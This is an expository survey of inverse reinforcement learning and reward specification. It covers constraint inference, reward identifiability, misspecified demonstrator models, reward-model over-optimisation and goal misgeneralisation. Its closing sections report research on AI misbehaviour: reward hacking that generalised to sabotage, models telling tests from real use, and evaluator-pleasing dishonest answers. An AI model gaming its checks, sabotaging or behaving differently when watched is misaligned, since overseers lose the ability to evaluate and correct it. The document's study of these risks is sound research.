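Most neural methods learn what is forbidden by running policies that may break the rules, or by using recordings of them. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead generates the bad examples in a learned model of the environment. Its method, CF-KKT, takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, perturbs the actions at random and predicts what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the original, including the estimated value of its final state, CF-KKT treats it as evidence of a violation. This is sound if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, because an optimal expert would have taken any better option that was permitted.

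The demonstrations provide a second training signal. If the expert could get more reward by moving slightly in some direction but doesn't, a constraint must be blocking that direction. For example, a driver who holds exactly 100 km/h on an empty road, although her reward keeps rising with speed, is probably at a limit.

When the designer knows the form of the rule, very little data may be enough. A related method used one trajectory to place a boundary at −2.98 in one simulated task and at −2.05 in another, where the true position was −3 in both. Rules with unknown shapes are harder to infer. In four simulated mazes, the unsafe regions predicted by CF-KKT had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main competing method, scored 0.425, even though it also used recordings that could include violations.

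The team then tested five simulated robots with hidden rules. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps. In the last column, a neural network fitted to the reward's values replaces the exact reward formula.

| Robot and rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, exact reward | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant: limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
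| Hopper: limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah: limit on position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker: limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the exact reward, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%, though the HalfCheetah difference is small compared with the variation between runs. None of the robots always obeyed its rule. The experiment also used some unsafe data. The constraint was learned only from safe demonstrations, but the robots' final policies also trained on 200,000 recorded steps from a dataset of suboptimal behaviour, after the learned constraint had filtered out those it classified as unsafe.

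With a learned reward, CF-KKT did worse than ICSDICE on two of the five tasks. CF-KKT depends on the reward's slope, and a network can predict rewards well while getting the slope wrong. Also training the network to match the true slopes lowered violations on those two tasks to 67.0 and 51.1, but this requires the true reward.

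## How much of the demonstrator's reward can be recovered?

Even a learner that could watch the taxi driver forever and knew the exact probability of every turn she makes couldn't determine her reward, because many different rewards lead to exactly those probabilities. This ambiguity remains even if the learner has the right model of how she turns preferences into choices. If the model is wrong, the learner can also confidently infer the wrong reward.

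### Rewards that fit equally well

Suppose a demonstrator takes the better of two routes 73% of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how random her choices are. A difference of 1 at temperature 1 produces a 73/27 split, and so does a difference of 2 at temperature 2, so her choices determine only $\Delta/\lambda$. This doesn't matter if a planner uses her reward alone, since doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best. But if a designer adds a penalty of 1.5 to the better route because it passes a school, the other route becomes best if the difference was 1 but not if it was 2.

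Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is harder to deal with. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

As with the token rewards of a fine-tuned language model, the additions cancel along a trajectory, so if the potential is zero at the destination, their total is the same for every route from the same starting point. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only these additions to a reward are certain to preserve the best policy when the environment is unknown.

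For the maximum causal entropy model, the remaining freedom has an exact formula. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result that, for any function $V$ of the state, the policy $\pi$ is optimal under the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

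This rearranges the earlier equations for $Q$ and $V$ and adds a temperature and a discount. Every choice of $V$ gives a reward that fits perfectly, so the reward has one free number for each state. On a network like Pittsburgh's, that would be more than 300,000.

The logarithm also makes the recovered reward sensitive to how often rare actions occur. A driver who takes a turn once in 1,000 visits behaves almost exactly like one who takes it once in 10,000, but at temperature 1 their inferred rewards for that turn differ by 2.3.

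Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features rules out many of the rewards that would otherwise fit the demonstrations. The Pittsburgh team used 22 features of roads and turns, for example, and no weighted sum of these gives a bonus for getting closer to the destination. Rolland and colleagues show more generally that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify, as long as the true reward can be written in terms of those features.

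### When the rooms are swapped

Shaping matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot stands in a hall where a red door leads to a room with a charger and a blue door leads to an empty room. Its true reward is 1 for being in the room with the charger. Shaping with a potential of 1 for that room and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting, changes the reward to 1 for going through the red door and $1 - 1 = 0$ for being in the room. At temperature 1, the robot chooses the red door 73% of the time under either reward.

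Now someone moves the charger to the room behind the blue door. With the true reward, the robot chooses the blue door 73% of the time. With the shaped reward, which is given for going through the red door, it still chooses red 73% of the time, so it usually ends up in the empty room.

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL to separate the reward from the shaping. Like the adversarial method of Finn and colleagues, it puts a reward inside a discriminator, but it judges single steps instead of whole trajectories. It splits the learned function into two parts:

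$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

Training fits both $g$ and $h$. The learner then keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$, which has absorbed the shaping. Without the split, the best $f$ is $\log \pi$, the reward that the formula above gives when $V$ is zero everywhere. In the door example, that reward is −0.31 for the red door, −1.31 for the blue door and zero for either room, so it fails in the same way after the swap.

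The split recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition called decomposability. A chessboard on which every move takes the piece to a square of the other colour doesn't satisfy it. A bonus for all white squares doesn't affect which moves are best, because every path alternates between white and black. If the piece can also stand still, the bonus does affect its choices, and the ambiguity disappears.

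Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward that transfers to every possible environment must depend only on the state. The guarantee therefore does not cover a driver who dislikes the act of turning left, unless the state records the turn she has just made.

The first experiments with adversarial IRL used small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where a learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward up to a constant. The next experiments used simulated control tasks, with new policies trained on the learned rewards after the dynamics changed. The state-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. When nothing changed between training and testing, adversarial IRL did about as well as generative adversarial imitation. These results are good evidence that shaping causes real failures,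 but all the environments satisfied decomposability.

### The same preferences in two environments

Watching a demonstrator in a second environment can rule out rewards that fit its behavior in the first. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that if two agents have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or discount the future at different rates, at most one reward fits both agents, up to an added constant, provided the two problems differ enough. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential function in the first environment produces the same reward function as shaping it with another in the second, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

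Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that a computer can check. The formula for the reward must give the same result in both environments for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the values of the states in each environment, $2|S|$ numbers for $|S|$ states. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The reward is therefore identifiable up to this constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$, meaning that $2|S| - 1$ of the equations are independent. For a grid of 100 squares, the required rank is 199. Two versions of the grid reached it when the agent moved at random 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. A single version was enough if the two agents had different discount rates.

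The full reward can't be recovered from any number of environments if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A driver may enjoy sunshine, but her choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so it provides no evidence that she does. This gap doesn't matter for predicting her routes. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learned in two environments lead to an optimal policy in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would add no information about the reward. In a grid with random wind, they never recovered the full reward, but experts from four environments with different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern.

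These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how badly a recovered reward can transfer without that knowledge. The example has two states, and the expert's reward favors one of them. The expert's actions have no effect in the first environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the second. The rank condition holds however tiny that effect is. But the expert acts almost at random in both environments, so the exact opposite of its reward explains a finite set of demonstrations nearly as well. In a third environment where actions do control the state, a planner with the opposite reward would head for the wrong state.

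They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$, which measures how differently the two environments restrict the reward. Their bound on the error in a new environment is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. Its other constants are also very large. With rewards of at most 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount of 0.9, one factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The bound covers the worst case, and the experiments were more encouraging. Two experts moved around a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and the recovered reward transferred better when the winds were stronger. A reward recovered from a single environment can also transfer approximately, but only to environments similar enough to the original.

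### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to change, the learner should choose which environments the expert demonstrates in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm for this. For each available environment, it calculates how strongly the best policy there depends on each part of the reward. A demonstration is most useful where the policy depends on parts that earlier demonstrations revealed little about. The algorithm first takes each environment in turn, because its early estimates are too poor to guide the choice. After that, it always picks the environment where a demonstration should add the most information about the reward.

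After the warm-up, the guaranteed worst-case loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In other environments, some error can remain no matter how much data is collected, because the best policy there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

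In one test, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. A version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all non-goal squares equally.

Another test used sets of ten random environments with 20 states each. After 100 demonstrations, the team measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments (multiplied by 100 here, so lower is better):

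| Source of the demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen by the algorithm after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped substantially only when some were much more informative than others. The last two rows show that a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, even though transfer is the main reason to learn a reward. In this test, IRL beat cloning only when its demonstrations came from several environments. The guarantees require a reward that is linear in known features, and Villin and colleagues used simulated experts whose temperature the learner knew.

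### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Real people's temperature is unknown, and they may not follow the formula at all. Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is optimal, follows maximum causal entropy or is "Boltzmann-rational", which is the action-based model from the Pittsburgh comparison.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in these models are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They treat two rewards as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. They prove this happens exactly when the rewards differ by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, if the bridge is up half the time, crossing it could have a reward of −5 every time instead of 0 when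 it is down and −10 when it is up.

A model then tolerates a demonstrator who behaves as the model would predict for a reward equivalent to the true one. The only error that the maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann models tolerate is therefore a wrong temperature, since that only rescales the reward. If the learner needs only the right optimal policy and not the whole ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

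A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward and then mispredict choices when the delay changes. Suppose the driver can take a fare worth 1 now or wait ten steps at the airport for one worth 2. Her discount factor is 0.9 per step, so the airport fare is worth 0.70 to her now, and she takes the first fare slightly more often. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 infers from the same choices that the airport fare is worth only 0.77. If the wait shrinks to one step, the airport fare is worth 1.8 to her now and she prefers it, but the learner values it at 0.76 and still predicts that she will take the first fare more often.

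This sort of error is likely in practice, because evidence from psychology suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier attempts to include such findings in IRL, including models of hyperbolic discounting (where the discount per step is steeper for short delays than for long ones) and of attitudes to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

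### Can simplicity separate preferences from mistakes?

A more ambitious learner could try to infer how people plan as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't provide both. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns rewards into policies. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward at all, some planner produces that policy. These three descriptions of the taxi driver all predict the same trips:

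- She wants to take exactly the turns she takes, and she chooses well.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these turns whatever her reward is.
- She wants to avoid every turn she takes, and she always chooses the worst option.

Watching her in more cities doesn't help, since each description can be extended to fit whatever she does there. A cautious assistant can't rule out a large loss by choosing a compromise policy either. Any policy falls short of the best possible total by some amount under a reward $R$, and by some amount under the opposite reward $-R$. These two shortfalls add up to the range between the best and worst totals under $R$, so one of them is at least half that range.

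Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations, but simplicity doesn't identify the true reward here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Such a program needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second description of the driver is her policy plus a few instructions, so it is almost as simple as an explanation can be. This is true even of a chess player whose moves are easiest to describe as trying to win, because the program can put the goal of winning inside the planner and leave the reward at zero. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so the opposite of the true reward is about as simple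 as the true one.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and call their main results semi-formal. They only need to assume that operations such as reversing a sign take little code in a reasonable language, which is hard to dispute.

The usual reply is to add assumptions about how people plan, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this is necessary. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, allowed for a few specific biases, such as short-sightedness, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This excludes planners that ignore the reward or always choose the worst option. Maximum-entropy IRL is stricter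 and allows only one form of planner. The argument therefore leaves IRL possible but shows that its assumptions about planning can't come from the same behaviour. Learning a planner separately from the reward is possible in principle, but according to Skalse and Abate, a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

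An assumption about planning can be fairly weak. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. For demonstrator $k$, with policy $\pi_k$ and limit $\epsilon_k$, they keep every reward that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_k, r) \le \epsilon_k.$$

The rewards that satisfy this for all the demonstrators form the feasible reward set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set or leave it unchanged. The set still includes useless rewards, such as one that is constant everywhere, so the method picks the reward that maximizes the average margin by which the demonstrators outperform a policy known to be worse.

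Suppose a route has five junctions, each with a shortcut that saves one minute, and each of five drivers knows a different shortcut. Every driver then saves one minute, four fewer than possible. Each shortcut is used in only 20% of the pooled trips, so maximum-entropy IRL penalizes it with a reward of −1.39. With a shortfall limit of 4 for every driver and a comparison policy that never takes a shortcut, the new method gives each shortcut a reward of 1. The best route under that reward uses all five shortcuts, although no driver took that route.

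Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten a trip. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the best possible under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
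| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, no demonstrator was near-optimal, but the feasible set still came close to the right answer. Maximum entropy barely improved, much as in the example with the shortcuts.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a series of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The experiment measured how often the learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrators, the rate was 70.2% for the feasible-set method and 32.3% for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy therefore did worse than giving every answer the same score, which would get 50%.

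The new method reached 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, so combining demonstrators accounts for only part of its lead. Kim and colleagues tested whether the score could rank answers, but didn't use it to train a language model to produce better ones. The method also needs a limit for each demonstrator, which can exclude the true reward if it is too strict and admits many wrong ones if it is too loose. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but that check requires some other way to tell good behaviour from bad.

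## What can go wrong when designers specify only part of an objective?

Every method so far needs a designer to specify part of the objective in advance, such as a list of road features, a rule for comparing body parts or a question for a judge. The rest is learned from data. This can go wrong in three ways. The features or the formula may leave out something the designer cares about. The learned parameters may measure something the designer didn't intend. And a policy trained on the finished reward may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn reward during training.

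### Left turns and schools

Suppose the taxi driver dislikes left turns only because, in her part of town, every left turn takes her past a school. The designer doesn't know this and gives the model a count of left turns but no information about schools. The model fits the hospital trips perfectly, with the same weight as before, −0.834 per left turn.

The taxi company then uses this reward in another town, where the straight road passes a school and the only alternative has one left turn and no school. The driver would take the straight road 30% of the time. The model takes it 70% of the time because its reward accounts for the left turn but not the school.

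More trips from the first town wouldn't reveal the mistake, since both explanations predict the same routes there. Adding a feature for schools wouldn't be enough either. If every left turn in the data passes a school, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, and a small penalty on squared weights would split that sum evenly. In the new town, both roads would then have a reward of about −0.417, and the model would choose the road past the school half the time. The designer needs the school feature and some trips that include a school without a left turn or a left turn without a school.

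### When more optimisation makes things worse

An optimiser that can keep increasing an incomplete objective can do more damage than one that only chooses between two roads. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot maximises its own objective.

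Suppose two attributes share 10 units, so $a + b = 10$, and the true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. The designer tells the robot only that more $a$ is good. At $a = 1$ the true value is 4. Raising $a$ to 5 increases the value to 4.47, because each extra unit of $a$ adds more than the lost unit of $b$ takes away. Raising $a$ further reduces the true value. At $a = 9$ it is back to 4, and at $a = 10$ it is 3.16, lower than at the start.

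Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when this must happen. For each level of true value $u$, there is a set of feasible states with true value at least $u$. Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or has true value below $u$. Then, for any incomplete objective and any $u$, full optimisation ends with a true value of at most $u$, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the sets are not all compact, this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective. The result doesn't depend on the robot's optimisation algorithm.

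Small changes to the example show what the two conditions do. If the true value were $a + b$, shifting units from $b$ to $a$ would never lower it. The compactness condition rules out cases where one attribute can make up for another without limit. In the square-root version, $b$ can't fall below zero, so the true value stops falling at 3.16. If the true value were $\log a + \log b$ instead, it would start at 2.20, peak at 3.22 and then fall without limit as $b$ approached zero, reaching −4.6 at $b = 0.001$.

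The paper applies the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers optimise only those two. If the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, its value is 16. Optimisation first raises the value to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then lowers it to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

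The theorem concerns an optimiser that never stops. Maximum-entropy IRL gives some protection because its policy matches the demonstrator's averages on the listed features instead of pushing them to an extreme. A planner that looks for the single best route under the same reward lacks this protection. Neither method includes an incentive to preserve the features that the designer left out.

### A body-part detector that keeps learning

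Designers learn part of the objective from data to fill such gaps, but the learned part can come to represent something they didn't intend. In Hu and colleagues' image experiment, the designers fixed the rule that body-part labels in the generated and true pictures should agree, but the pretrained parser that assigned those labels kept adapting alongside the generator.

Nothing in that adaptation requires the label "arm" to keep marking arms. If the parser swapped "arm" and "leg" in every picture, all the scores would stay the same, because the rule checks only for agreement. Training raises the scores of real photographs and lowers those of generated ones, and the parser can do both without labeling body parts correctly. For a real photograph, the rule compares the picture with itself, so the parser can raise the score just by giving more confident labels. For a generated picture, the parser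 can lower the score by reacting to any difference from the true picture, such as blurred fabric or an odd skin texture.

The adapted constraint produced much better pictures than the frozen one. The parser may have become better at finding arms in fashion photographs, as Hu and colleagues wanted, or it may have turned partly into a general detector of fake pictures whose outputs are still labeled as body parts. They didn't report the parser's accuracy after it adapted, so we can't tell which happened. A complete change is unlikely because the parser started out identifying body parts and the base model already had an ordinary discriminator to detect fakes. But an engineer who reused the constraint to check poses in medical images, for example, would need to know which explanation was right.

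Their text experiment gives more direct evidence that specifying a constraint's form doesn't determine what it measures. The same network, with the same task of recovering missing words, helped or harmed the generator depending on its training objective. Similarly, the judge that Bou and colleagues trained to recognise real grant abstracts came to reward invented preliminary findings.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

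A learned reward that is only slightly wrong can become a bad guide under enough optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

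The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score well. The positions of the peak and of the return to zero follow from setting the derivative, and then the formula itself, to zero:

| | Best-of-$N$ sampling | Reinforcement learning |
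|---|---|---|
| Gold score, relative to the start | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Peak | $d = \alpha/2\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| All improvement gone | $d = \alpha/\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the improvement from best-of-$N$ sampling peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 drafts per answer. It would disappear at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million. The team worked out the best-of-$N$ formula from tests with up to 1,000 drafts and confirmed it with up to 60,000.

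For the gold score to fall, the small reward model's errors must get worse as the answers move away from those in the training data. Random errors alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that the reward model scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average by the gold standard, so a higher score still tends to mean a better answer. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of how the errors can get worse. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

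Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model didn't make over-optimisation worse, although it had less to gain. Adding a KL penalty to the reward didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, but the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

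The curves have limitations. The gold standard was a model, so the curves leave out any difference between its judgements and what people want. The small models had the same architecture as the gold model, which may have made them unusually good at imitating it. The rewards were learned from comparisons, so the study applies to rewards learned from demonstrations only by analogy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern without using a separate reward model. They used direct preference optimisation and two similar methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the models diverged further from the starting model, quality rose and then fell. When the training allowed a large divergence, the models were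 often at their best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that how accurately a model's implied reward predicted people's choices was almost unrelated to how good its summaries were. This is a problem because developers often use this accuracy to decide whether a reward is good enough.

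### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A trained policy can pursue a different goal even when the reward function is right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, handling the obstacles competently on the way. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

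This is known as goal misgeneralisation. It resembles the mistake about schools and left turns, except that the error is now in the policy. Google's route planner uses the learned rewards every time someone asks for directions, so it has no separate goal that could drift away from them. A trained policy, by contrast, doesn't use its reward function after training and relies only on the behaviour it learned from that reward.

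In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in small mazes to look for patterns in which goal a policy learns when several would have earned the same reward. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most were then trained again with a different object. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

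The agents chose between objects in a surprisingly orderly way, although they had never faced such choices in training. Brown and Young analysed 108 of the agents by giving each object a score and assuming that the difference between two scores determines how often an agent prefers one object to the other. IRL uses the same kind of model for people. Under this model, an agent that takes a red cross over a blue ring 73% of the time, and the ring over a black diamond 73% of the time, should take the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

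Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, so an agent trained to reach a red cross was more likely to go for a blue cross than for a red ring. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that were not part of the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a model with a few variables that simulates this process and predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

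The work used tiny agents in 8-by-8 mazes and doesn't show that language models behave the same way. But it gives a reason to doubt that the last reward a model trains on determines what it pursues. Developers train language models in several stages, and each stage could have a lasting effect on the model's goals.

Better feedback can't rule out such failures. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

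In training, a policy that answers honestly scores the same as one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct. Suppose a system answers questions about the weather, and its developers grade answers about wind by reading an anemometer that works perfectly throughout training. Both policies get full marks. If the anemometer later jams at zero during a gale, the honest policy reports strong winds, which it can infer from other measurements, while the second policy reports calm. The theorem establishes only that the second policy is possible. Experiments like those in the mazes are a way to start measuring how often training would produce it.

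### Reward hacking in production training

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a language model learns to exploit its reward in training environments the company actually uses. The reward came from automatic checks on programming tasks, not from demonstrations. The researchers first gave the model information about tricks that pass the checks without solving the task. The model began using these tricks during reinforcement learning, and then also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the checks, including attempts at sabotage.

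Two of the failures described above seem to combine here. "Pass the checks" was an incomplete version of "solve the task", which explains the tricks. The checks didn't reward sabotage, however, so that behaviour must have come from how the model generalised. Since the researchers supplied the tricks, the study is better evidence about the consequences of reward hacking than about how often models discover it unaided. It is also only indirect evidence about IRL, although the mechanism doesn't seem to require a hand-written reward, and a learned reward with a loophole could have the same effect.

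Testing before release may not catch such behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in every test and pursue something else after release.

### Can designers just write a complete objective?

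Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem with contracts for decades. A contract might say "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" without saying what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People can't think of every situation, working out and writing the terms takes effort, and some things that matter are impossible to check. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

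In one example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets and never finishing the race. A designer could easily fix that reward once someone had noticed the problem, but the argument is that there will always be another omission that nobody has noticed yet.

I find no serious objection in this literature to the claim that gaps are normal, but that doesn't mean they usually cause harm. Most contracts have gaps and still work well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that courts and customs supply the missing terms. A farmer selling peas, for example, knows without asking that the buyer doesn't want rotten ones. A robot that optimises a reward function has none of this unless someone builds it in. They also note that it can be sensible to leave a contract incomplete when both sides expect to learn more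 and renegotiate. By the same reasoning, an incomplete reward is much less worrying if the designer can still change it.

### When is an incomplete objective catastrophic?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to establish when a fixed objective leads to disaster. They compare an untrained robot that acts at random with an extremely capable robot that has an arbitrary goal. The untrained robot probably falls over, which is useless but harmless. The capable one may rearrange the world to suit its goal, which could be far worse. In their definition, a result is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between these two outcomes.

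Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that an objective must contain to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, v_0).$$

Here $v$ is the threshold, and $v_0$ is the average value of optimising an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $v_0$. The number $p$ is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about the single outcome that is easiest to reach, averaged over the environments it might face.

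If $v$ is 0.5 and $v_0$ is 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be reached with probability above one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so specifying the objective would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far greater. For a system that maintains software, one outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. A safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

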